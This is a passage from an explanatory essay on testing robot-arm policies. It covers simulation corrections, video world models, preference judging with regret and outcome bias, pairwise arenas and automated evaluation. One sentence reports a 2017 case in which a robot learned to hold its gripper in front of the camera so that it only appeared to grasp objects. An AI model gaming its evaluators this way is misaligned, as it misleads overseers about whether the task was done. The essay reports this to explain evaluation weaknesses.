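p = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

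where f is the result of a simulated run, Y is the result of a real one, N is the number of extra simulated runs, and n is the number of pairs. The first sum is the simulated success rate, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and they have used it with other kinds of prediction, such as a computer's classification of galaxies.

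Suppose the kitchen arm succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further scenes, it succeeds 84% of the time in simulation and 74% of the time for real. The simulator is therefore too optimistic by about 10 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

85% + (74% − 84%) = 75%

The tester could have reported the 74% from the real trials alone, with a margin of error of about 12.2 percentage points. Whether the simulations improve on that depends on how often the two results in a pair agree. All of these cases fit the percentages above:

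| Pairs with success only in simulation | Pairs with success only for real | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 75% | ±8.6 points |
| 7 | 2 | 75% | ±11.6 points |
| 11 | 6 | 75% | ±16.1 points |

The last row is roughly what to expect from a simulator whose results have nothing to do with the real ones. Adding 1,000 of its runs makes the estimate worse than using the 50 real trials alone. More simulation can't fix this, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. (These margins use a standard approximation. SureSim uses a more careful calculation that holds for small samples.)

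The method requires fair sampling but not an accurate simulator. The tester must draw all the scenes independently from the same test distribution and choose at random which ones to set up physically. If the tester picks the 50 scenes that are easiest to build, the correction may be wrong for the other 1,000. The tester must also simulate each physical scene, using the same procedure as for the other scenes.

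Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using computer models generated from one photograph of each. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. With 60 real objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the interval for its average score narrowed from 18.7 percentage points to 16. By their measure, reaching an interval that narrow took over 25% fewer real trials with SureSim than it would have without simulation.

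For π₀, a more general policy, the saving was over 20% when the object could start in any of four positions. When the team left out the hardest position, the saving disappeared. The policy then did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. The correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about −0.05, from 0.59 with all four positions. For the tomato policy, it was 0.72.

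To get even these correlations, the team gave the real and simulated runs the same random seed and averaged each simulated result over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square. They still describe predicting the real outcome from a single starting position as extremely challenging, and the real robot didn't always get the same result from the same position. Their extra simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones, so the sampling assumption held only approximately.

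*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a new policy that nobody has run. It combines simulated episodes of the new policy with real recordings of an old one, and reweights the recordings by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions. The resulting intervals were as narrow as or narrower than those from real data alone, and still contained the true value as often as they should. But each recording's weight is a product over all its steps, as in importance sampling, so the method still has difficulty with long episodes and with new policies that differ greatly from the old one.

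### Simulators made from pictures

Modelling every object in a simulated scene by hand is slow, so several recent systems build their scenes from images of real ones. *RobotArena ∞* uses ordinary videos of robots at work. Its software works out where the camera stood, turns each object in the picture into a three-dimensional shape, and adjusts the simulated motors until the arm moves as it did in the video. The motor settings are therefore inferred from the recording, as in the first step of a counterfactual simulation. Google's AI model Gemini estimates the objects' physical properties from the picture, which doesn't show, for example, whether a closed carton is full.

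The system has been checked little against reality. Its developers compared simulated and real trials of one task, putting a carrot on a plate, using three policies. Two policies succeeded in both and one failed in both. That is encouraging, but coin tosses would match all three results one time in eight. All the policies the developers compared scored much lower in 70 automatically built scenes than in four that other researchers had built by hand to imitate the same set of recordings. The policies' ranking was the same in both sets. The automatic scenes may contain harder tasks, or flaws in the scenes may be making the policies fail, and only real trials could show which.

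*PolaRiS* (2025), another evaluator in this family, starts from scans of real scenes. A scan doesn't record weight or friction, so someone still has to estimate them.

A learned world model uses no physics program. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, further trained Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on recordings of robots. Given images from the robot's four cameras and the movements a policy has chosen, the model generates what the cameras would show next. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the result and judge whether the robot succeeded.

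This is closer to simulating a fresh episode that begins with the same view than to re-running the recorded one, because the model gets only the opening images. It doesn't use anything the rest of the recording revealed about the cup's weight or the fingertips, and instead fills in such details with something typical of its training videos.

The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The model ranked the versions well, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. One measure of agreement the team used is Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and real rates lie on a rising straight line. If three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real trials, and a simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is half the real rate.

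Their other measure, the mean maximum rank violation, penalises ranking errors more when the policies' real success rates are further apart. For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference between its real success rate and theirs. The tester then averages these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. Those two each have a violation of 0.10 and the third has none, so the average is about 0.07.

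The team also used an image editor to change the opening pictures, then made the same changes in the real scene. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would matter most, a coloured cloth in the background less, and an extra soft toy on the table least. The correlation was 0.86 and the rank violation 0.06. Both figures come from only a handful of conditions, so luck could easily have made them somewhat better or worse. The videos also suggested why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot went for a more familiar object, a banana.

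An engineer can use these rankings to decide which policy or change to test first, but shouldn't read the predicted percentages as real success rates without a correction like SureSim's. Video models are particularly weak at contact, which the Gemini Robotics Team lists among the difficulties that have held them back as simulators. Badithela and colleagues also warn that these models can generate events that wouldn't happen. Physics programs have trouble with contact too, and *RobotArena ∞* gives the example of plugging a charger into a socket. Many robot arm failures begin with contact, such as when a finger clips a rim or a grip starts to slide.

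The world model can be trusted more when it is used only to suggest what to check. The Gemini Robotics Team used it to generate scenes with hazards such as knives or a person's hand nearby, looked for dangerous behaviour in the resulting videos, and reproduced some of it on the real robot. The team found those cases without putting anyone at risk. A dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the videos could still occur on the real robot, especially if it depends on how something slips or breaks.

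## What do judges learn, and teach, when they compare episodes?

Judges often watch two episodes, whether real, simulated or generated as video, and say which is better instead of scoring each one separately. Researchers use these preferences to rank policies and to train new ones. A judge who mistakes luck for skill can therefore mislead a buyer about the current policy and teach the next one to take the same risks.

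### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, popularised a way of training on such verdicts. Their judges watched pairs of short clips, or segments, of simulated robots and video games. The method repeats four steps:

1. The policy attempts the task, and a program cuts segments out of the recordings.
2. A judge watches two segments and picks the better one.
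3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number, its reward, so that the segments judges pick tend to have the higher totals.
4. The policy practises by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can.

A logistic formula connects the totals, R₁ and R₂, to the judge's choice:

P(judge prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

If two segments have equal totals, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises a segment's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For example, if the model gives 1 point to the segment the judge picked and 2 points to the other, the formula gives the judge's choice a chance of only 27%, so training raises the first total and lowers the second.

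Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 choices took about five hours of human work, or less than four seconds each. A judge can't work out in four seconds how a robot would cope with a wet counter, and the reward model learns only from what judges notice. OpenAI's 2017 post about this work describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

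### Judging the outcome or the decision

The total in the formula counts only the rewards that arrive during the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call it the partial return:

partial return = Σ r_t

A judge who follows this rule is judging outcomes. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge decisions instead, according to their regret:

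regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

Here V*(s) is the average future reward the best possible policy would collect from state s. Q*(s, a) is the average if the robot first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The difference between them is how much reward the robot loses on average by taking action a, and it is zero when a is the best choice. The logistic formula stays the same, except that the judge now tends to prefer the segment with less regret.

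Their example of a bad decision with a lucky outcome is buying a lottery ticket that wins. If a £2 ticket has a one in a million chance of winning £1 million, it pays back £1 on average, so buying it has a regret of £1 whether or not it wins. A winning ticket has a partial return of £999,998. Judges who compare outcomes would prefer a clip of the winner to a clip of somebody keeping their £2, but judges who compare decisions would prefer the second clip.

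In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and it ends just before the crash. A second clip shows a car that begins in the same kind of danger and escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape costs any reward during its clip, so the partial return favours the car that is about to crash. If nothing is left to chance, regret simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

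Suppose a scrape scores −5 points and a crash scores −100. The first car starts in a safe position worth 0 and ends in one worth −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts in a position worth −5, because a scrape is the best available result, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

A judge can't calculate regret from a recording alone, because V* and Q* depend on what would have happened after other actions or with different luck. For example, suppose the arm that holds a cup with a light squeeze earns 1 point for shelving it and loses 10 for breaking it, and a firm squeeze would always work. If the light squeeze slips a fifth of the time with worn fingertips, its average result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and its regret is 2.2. With fresh fingertips that never slip, its regret is 0. When the cup stays in the grip, the two clips look the same, so a judge needs to know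 something about the fingertips to tell which decision was bad.

Even an unlimited number of outcome comparisons may not show whether a risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues prove this with a robot that has two options. The safe one always earns 0. The risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. If the prize is 11, the risk is worth taking, because it earns 0.5 points on average. If the prize is 9, the risk loses 0.5 points on average. A judge who always picks the better outcome will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so the choices don't reveal which policy is right. (Judges who are sometimes inconsistent can reveal more, if their inconsistency follows the logistic formula, because they make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.)

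To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues asked them to compare clips of a delivery van on a grid of streets. The van earned points for reaching its destination and lost points for hitting a sheep. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the team had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the choices people made, so neither formula predicted them very well.

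The study is evidence that people care about where a clip begins and ends as well as the points in between. It doesn't show that they would recognize a lucky outcome, because every action in that task had a fixed result.

Most training software still assumes that people judge by partial return, and it often works anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret, the software learns how much worse each action is than the best one, then treats that number as a reward. If the numbers were exactly right, a policy that maximized their total would still be the best policy. If they are slightly wrong, going round in a circle can seem to earn reward, and the policy may do that forever. The paper's tests of this used only computer-generated choices.

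### Teaching the judges

If people don't judge the way the software assumes, one option is to change how they judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this: showing judges the partial return or regret of each clip, training them to follow one of the rules, and only rewording the question.

Showing judges the numbers or training them brought them close to following either rule. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for some rules in some settings. The training didn't always carry over to a new task, where it had no effect for one of the rules, possibly because the judges were tired. Showing the numbers works only if somebody already knows the true rewards, and then there is little need for judges.

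Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also separate regret from change in expected return, which is easy to confuse with it when chance is involved. Change in expected return is the partial return plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position. In one example, a delivery van can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. A van that foolishly enters the tunnel and comes out close to its destination has a high change in expected return but also a high regret. A judge who sees the van near its destination and approves could be judging by change in expected return while believing they are judging the decision.

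In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that judges may not know what the best policy would do. They assume instead that a judge adds up the reward in the segment and then estimates how well the policy shown would do afterwards. This is more realistic, since a person can see that a robot is moving towards its goal without knowing the ideal route. But it makes the judge's guess about unseen behaviour part of the training data. Their method allows for errors in that guess up to a fixed size, but a judge who mistakes the playback policy for a camera-guided one could be wrong by almost the whole value of the task.

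With their method, researchers can show the same pair of clips to several judges and convert the share who prefer each clip into a difference in reward. If eight out of ten prefer the first clip, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Asking more judges reduces the effect of one careless judge, but not the effect of luck in the episodes, because all ten judges watched the same lucky success.

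### One pair of episodes

Luck matters a great deal in a single comparison. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time and policy B succeeds 70% of the time, and each attempts the task once:

- A succeeds and B fails with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.
- B succeeds and A fails with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%.
- Both succeed or both fail with probability 0.63 + 0.03 = 66%.

A judge who goes by success will pick the better policy, A, in 27% of pairs and the worse one in 7%. In the other 66%, both policies succeed or both fail, and the judge has to decide on appearance, such as which arm moved more smoothly. If appearance favours each policy equally often, the judge prefers A in 27 + 33 = 60% of pairs, only slightly better than a coin toss.

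Appearance matters even more when both policies are good. With success rates of 99% and 98%, about 97% of pairs end in a tie.

Smoothness in one episode is weak evidence about reliability. In the bowl-pushing experiment, one policy produced both very smooth and very jerky runs that succeeded. It can still be reasonable to prefer the smoother arm, because jerky motion may be a sign that a policy is struggling, and some customers want a robot that moves gently.

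### Lucky escapes

Judges can also give too much credit for luck even when they know better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better if they read that the patient survived than if they read that the patient died, even though they had all the information the doctor had. When asked, students said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

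A judge of robots usually has less information than those students, which partly excuses paying attention to the outcome. A judge who doesn't know how often a grip slips can reasonably learn something from seeing it hold. But it is a mistake to treat one outcome as strong evidence, or to keep relying on it after learning that rate.

Near misses are a harder case because the episode succeeds but suggests that a later one may fail. For example, a cup may land on the edge of the shelf, wobble and settle. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to see such events as successes. In a simulated Mars mission, participants who learned that a rover had survived earlier storms by luck were more willing to drive it through another one.

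Neither study involved people judging robots, so they don't show how large the effect would be for such judges. If it is similar, preference training would reward the policy almost as much for the wobbling cup as for a secure one. Training would then do little to make the policy place cups further from the edge until judges had seen enough of them fall.

### Choosing the clip

Sometimes a person has already selected the episodes that a judge sees. A policy that succeeds only 10% of the time will produce at least one success in 20 attempts with probability

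1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A robot policy's developer can usually produce a good clip in an afternoon. If a viewer thinks the policy's success rate is equally likely to be 99% or 10%, seeing it succeed in a randomly chosen episode should raise their estimate of the chance that the rate is 99% from 50% to 91%. If the developer picked the best of 20 attempts, that estimate should rise only to about 53%, because a policy with either success rate would very likely succeed at least once in 20 attempts.

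A team may select favorable episodes without intending to deceive anyone. It may delete recordings that end in a crash because they look like equipment faults, or send judges only the episodes that finished. A judge who compares the best clip from each of two policies learns mainly how good each policy looks when it works. To prevent this, the team can number the episodes before running them and let a program choose which ones to show.

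### Averaging out the luck

Nobody should rely on one pair of episodes, but luck will cancel out over enough randomly chosen pairs. If judges prefer policy A to policy B 60% of the time, a majority vote over 65 independent pairs will favour A about 95% of the time. Judges who abstain when both episodes succeed or both fail can need fewer pairs, because they no longer choose at random. About 25 pairs would then be enough to give A more wins than B with the same confidence.

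Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, tested this reply on physical robots at seven universities. For each comparison, a central computer picks two policies at random without naming them to the evaluator. The evaluator arranges any scene they like, writes an instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, say which they prefer, and explain why.

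To turn the choices into a ranking, the team gave each policy an ability score θ and applied the logistic formula to policies instead of segments:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions. But a comparison on an impossible task doesn't show which policy is better, and one policy may be good at opening drawers while another is good at picking things up. The team therefore also fitted a model with several hidden kinds of task. For each kind, it multiplies the chance that A does well by the chance that B doesn't, then averages the results over the kinds to get the chance that the evaluator prefers A.

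Atreya and colleagues collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the rankings these produced, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 episodes in total, and the team ranked the policies by average progress. The rankings from the comparisons agreed with this exhaustive ranking better than a conventional test did, in which each policy ran 44 episodes spread over 17 fixed tasks. The model with hidden kinds of task agreed best. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

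These results are good evidence that luck averages out, but the check was somewhat favourable to the comparisons because the exhaustive ranking used the same tasks and included the compared episodes, which made up two-sevenths of the total. The conventional test used different tasks, which may partly explain why its results differed.

### What averaging leaves out

Averaging over many comparisons removes luck, but not judges' consistent preference for how a run looks. Suppose B moves more smoothly, and judges choose it in 70% of the pairs where both policies succeed or both fail. They then prefer A in only 27 + 0.3 × 66 ≈ 47% of all pairs. More comparisons will increase certainty in a ranking that puts B, the less reliable policy, first. Evaluators in the RoboArena study often gave two runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more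 confidently.

Rare failures can also have almost no effect on the ranking. For example, a fast policy might break a cup in 5% of its runs, and a slow one in 0.1%. If judges prefer the faster run whenever neither breaks a cup, they will choose the fast policy in about 95% of comparisons, although it breaks 50 times as many cups. Each broken cup counts as one lost comparison, no matter how much worse it is than a few seconds' delay. Training on these choices would probably teach a robot to favor speed over reliability.

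The comparisons don't show how good either policy is. Two policies with success rates of 30% and 10% give the same split as A and B. The better one wins 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of pairs, the worse one wins 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, and 66% are ties. A buyer who knows only who won each comparison can't tell whether the better policy usually succeeds or usually fails. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting progress scores as well as preferences, which helps buyers judge this.

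The number of episodes also limits what the test can show about rare failures. Each of the seven policies ran about 175 times in the 612 comparisons, so a policy that never failed in those runs could still have a failure rate of about 1.7%.

Averaging doesn't cover untried conditions either. Evaluators in the RoboArena study chose their own scenes, which made the scenes varied but made it difficult to change only one condition at a time, as Atreya and colleagues point out. The study therefore can't replace a perturbation test.

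### Showing judges something better

A judge who sees several episodes at once needs to rely less on appearance. If the judge watches ten random episodes from each policy and counts the successes, A will have more in 81% of such comparisons, B will have more in 7%, and they will tie in 12%. The 20 episodes contain no more information than ten separate pairs would, but the judge can see that one policy dropped three cups and the other dropped one, and decide how much that matters.

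Judging batches also helps judges evaluate the risky option from Knox and colleagues' proof. Ten risky episodes might include five wins of 11 points and five losses of 10, for a total of 5 points, while ten safe ones earn nothing. A judge who compares the two batches can see that the risk is worth taking. The proof doesn't apply because the judge is comparing approximate distributions of outcomes. But the batch needs to be large enough to include the failures that matter, and ten episodes will almost never include a failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes.

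Another option is to choose the moments that a judge sees. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, suggest showing people what a policy does in states where it matters most which action it takes. By one of their definitions, a state is critical if

max_a Q(s, a) − average_a Q(s, a) > t

where Q is the policy's own estimate of the value of each action and t is a threshold. When an arm is crossing an empty stretch of counter, many movements are about equally good, but opening the gripper over a hard floor is much worse than keeping it closed. A short video of critical states can therefore reveal more than a long video of ordinary movement. The weakness of the method is that the estimates come from the policy. A policy that hasn't learned that a wet counter is dangerous won't mark it as critical, and that may be exactly the state a judge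 needs to see.

Judges can also compare runs with the same perturbation. If a tester moves the cup by 10 cm, a judge can easily tell the playback policy from the camera-guided one without relying on appearance. Knowing which perturbations to show requires the kinds of tests and searches that engineers use anyway.

Graded progress scores break some ties, mostly between weak policies. When two policies succeed 30% and 10% of the time, nearly all ties are cases where both fail, and a score can distinguish an arm that lifted the cup from one that never moved. When they succeed 90% and 70% of the time, nearly all ties are cases where both succeed, and both runs score 100. To tell those runs apart, the judge would need a scale that continues past success, perhaps with points for how far the cup is from the edge of the shelf.

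Whoever trains the policy can also choose a risk-sensitive objective, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A common one is the average reward over the worst 5% of episodes. Let a fast success be worth 10 points and a slow one 8, and let a breakage cost 30. These are the results for the fast and slow policies:

| | Success rate | Average reward | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 95% | 8.0 | −30 |
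| Slow policy | 99.9% | just under 8.0 | 7.2 |

The policies are almost equal on ordinary averages, but the slow one scores clearly better on the risk-sensitive objective. Somebody still has to set the 30-point penalty for a breakage, because a list of which clip looked better isn't enough to work it out. The training data must also contain breakages. The worst 5% of 60 episodes is only three, so an estimate from a test that small would be very rough.

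### Automating the trials and the judging

Many of these remedies need more episodes than people want to run by hand. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built *AutoEval*, a system that runs real trials day and night. After each attempt, an AI model classifies an image of the scene as a success or failure. A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, then puts the objects back. If this reset fails, the system calls a person.

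In one 24-hour period, the system ran about 850 episodes and needed help three times. Its results had a correlation of 0.942 with those from trials run by people, and it rarely ranked policies in the wrong order. After about eight hours, however, the motors overheated and the measured success rate drifted, so the robot now stops for 20 minutes every six hours.

The extra episodes help only if the scoring is correct. A close check of 50 trials of putting a toy eggplant in a sink found that the system had wrongly scored three as successes. At that error rate, the measured success rate would be about six percentage points too high, however many trials the robot ran. People can estimate and correct this error by checking a random sample of the recordings. The system also reports only success or failure, so a trial in which a cup wobbled on the edge before settling would count the same as any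 other success. It doesn't support tests with changed lighting or camera positions.

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison instead. Policies run in a simulator matched to a real two-armed robot, and an AI model describes how smoothly each run went, how far it got and how well the robot controlled its contact with objects. The AI model then compares two descriptions and picks a winner, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a ranking. Some of the team work for the robot's manufacturer.

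The team asked three people to judge 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings and compared the majority's choices with those of eight AI models. The models' choices matched the majority's on 78% to 87% of pairs for the LIBERO tasks and 88.5% to 93% for seven tasks modelled on the real robot. When the team swapped the order of the two videos, the models' choices stayed the same 91.5% of the time. The models were slightly biased towards the first video when the two were close, so the team randomised the order.

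Agreement with people shows that the AI models are reasonable substitutes for human judges, but not that either group can recognise a reliable policy. If people overrate a lucky success, a model whose ratings match theirs will overrate it too.

The final rankings matched real success rates closely, but the test was fairly easy. Three of the six policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of real trials and the other three in 2% to 7%, so almost any sensible judge would separate the two groups. The top two policies differed by only 2.1 percentage points, and the AI models ranked them in different orders. On LIBERO, one policy ranked above another that had a slightly higher success rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the higher-ranked policy's better execution, which may be right, but judges who broke ties by appearance would produce the same result.

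Apart from the usual doubts about simulators, the videos also show different policies from the ones that run on the real robot. The team trained each pair separately with the same recipe, one policy on simulated data and the other on real data. Their success rates differed by only about two points on average, so the rankings are useful for choosing which kind of model to train. But an unusual weakness in the network that controls the physical arm might never appear in the videos.

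### Spending 60 episodes

Suppose an engineer can afford 60 episodes with the physical kitchen arm. Running all of them under ordinary conditions would give the most precise success rate. Instead, the engineer decides beforehand to use 30 for ordinary repeats, 20 for perturbations and 10 for difficult cases that a search found in simulation. The results might look like this:

| Episodes | Successes | What they could support |
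|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary repeats, from random starting positions | 28 | A success rate between 78% and 99% in this kitchen |
| 10 with a 400-gram cup | 10 | A success rate between 69% and 100% with this cup |
| 10 with a measured bump halfway through | 4 | A success rate between 12% and 74% after this bump |
| 10 cases from the search | 3 | The physical arm can fail in at least some of these ways |

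Only the repeats estimate how often the arm will succeed in ordinary use, and 30 are far too few for a buyer who needs 99% reliability.

Even a few perturbed episodes are informative here because the bump had such a large effect. The 40 ordinary and bumped episodes included eight failures. If bumps made no difference, six or more of those failures would fall in the ten bumped episodes only about once in 800 tests. The engineer can conclude that the arm tolerates this bump badly, but can't tell how it would handle a gentler bump or one at another moment. The ten successes with the heavy cup suggest a weight margin of at least 100 grams, assuming heavier cups are never easier to handle.

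The seven failures among the searched cases give the engineer specific problems to fix, and they may put upper limits on some margins. They don't mean the arm fails 70% of the time in any kitchen, because the search picked those cases for being difficult.

The three groups together have 45 successes in 60 episodes, or 75%, which isn't the success rate under any conditions a customer will meet. A judge who watches a random mixture of these videos would be misled in the same way, so the engineer should label the groups and show them separately.

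If the engineer had used all 60 episodes for ordinary repeats and 56 had succeeded, the interval would have been 84% to 98% instead of 78% to 99%, a modest gain in precision. But the engineer would probably not have found out about the bump. For an arm behind a factory fence, where nobody can bump it, the extra repeats might still be the better use of the money.
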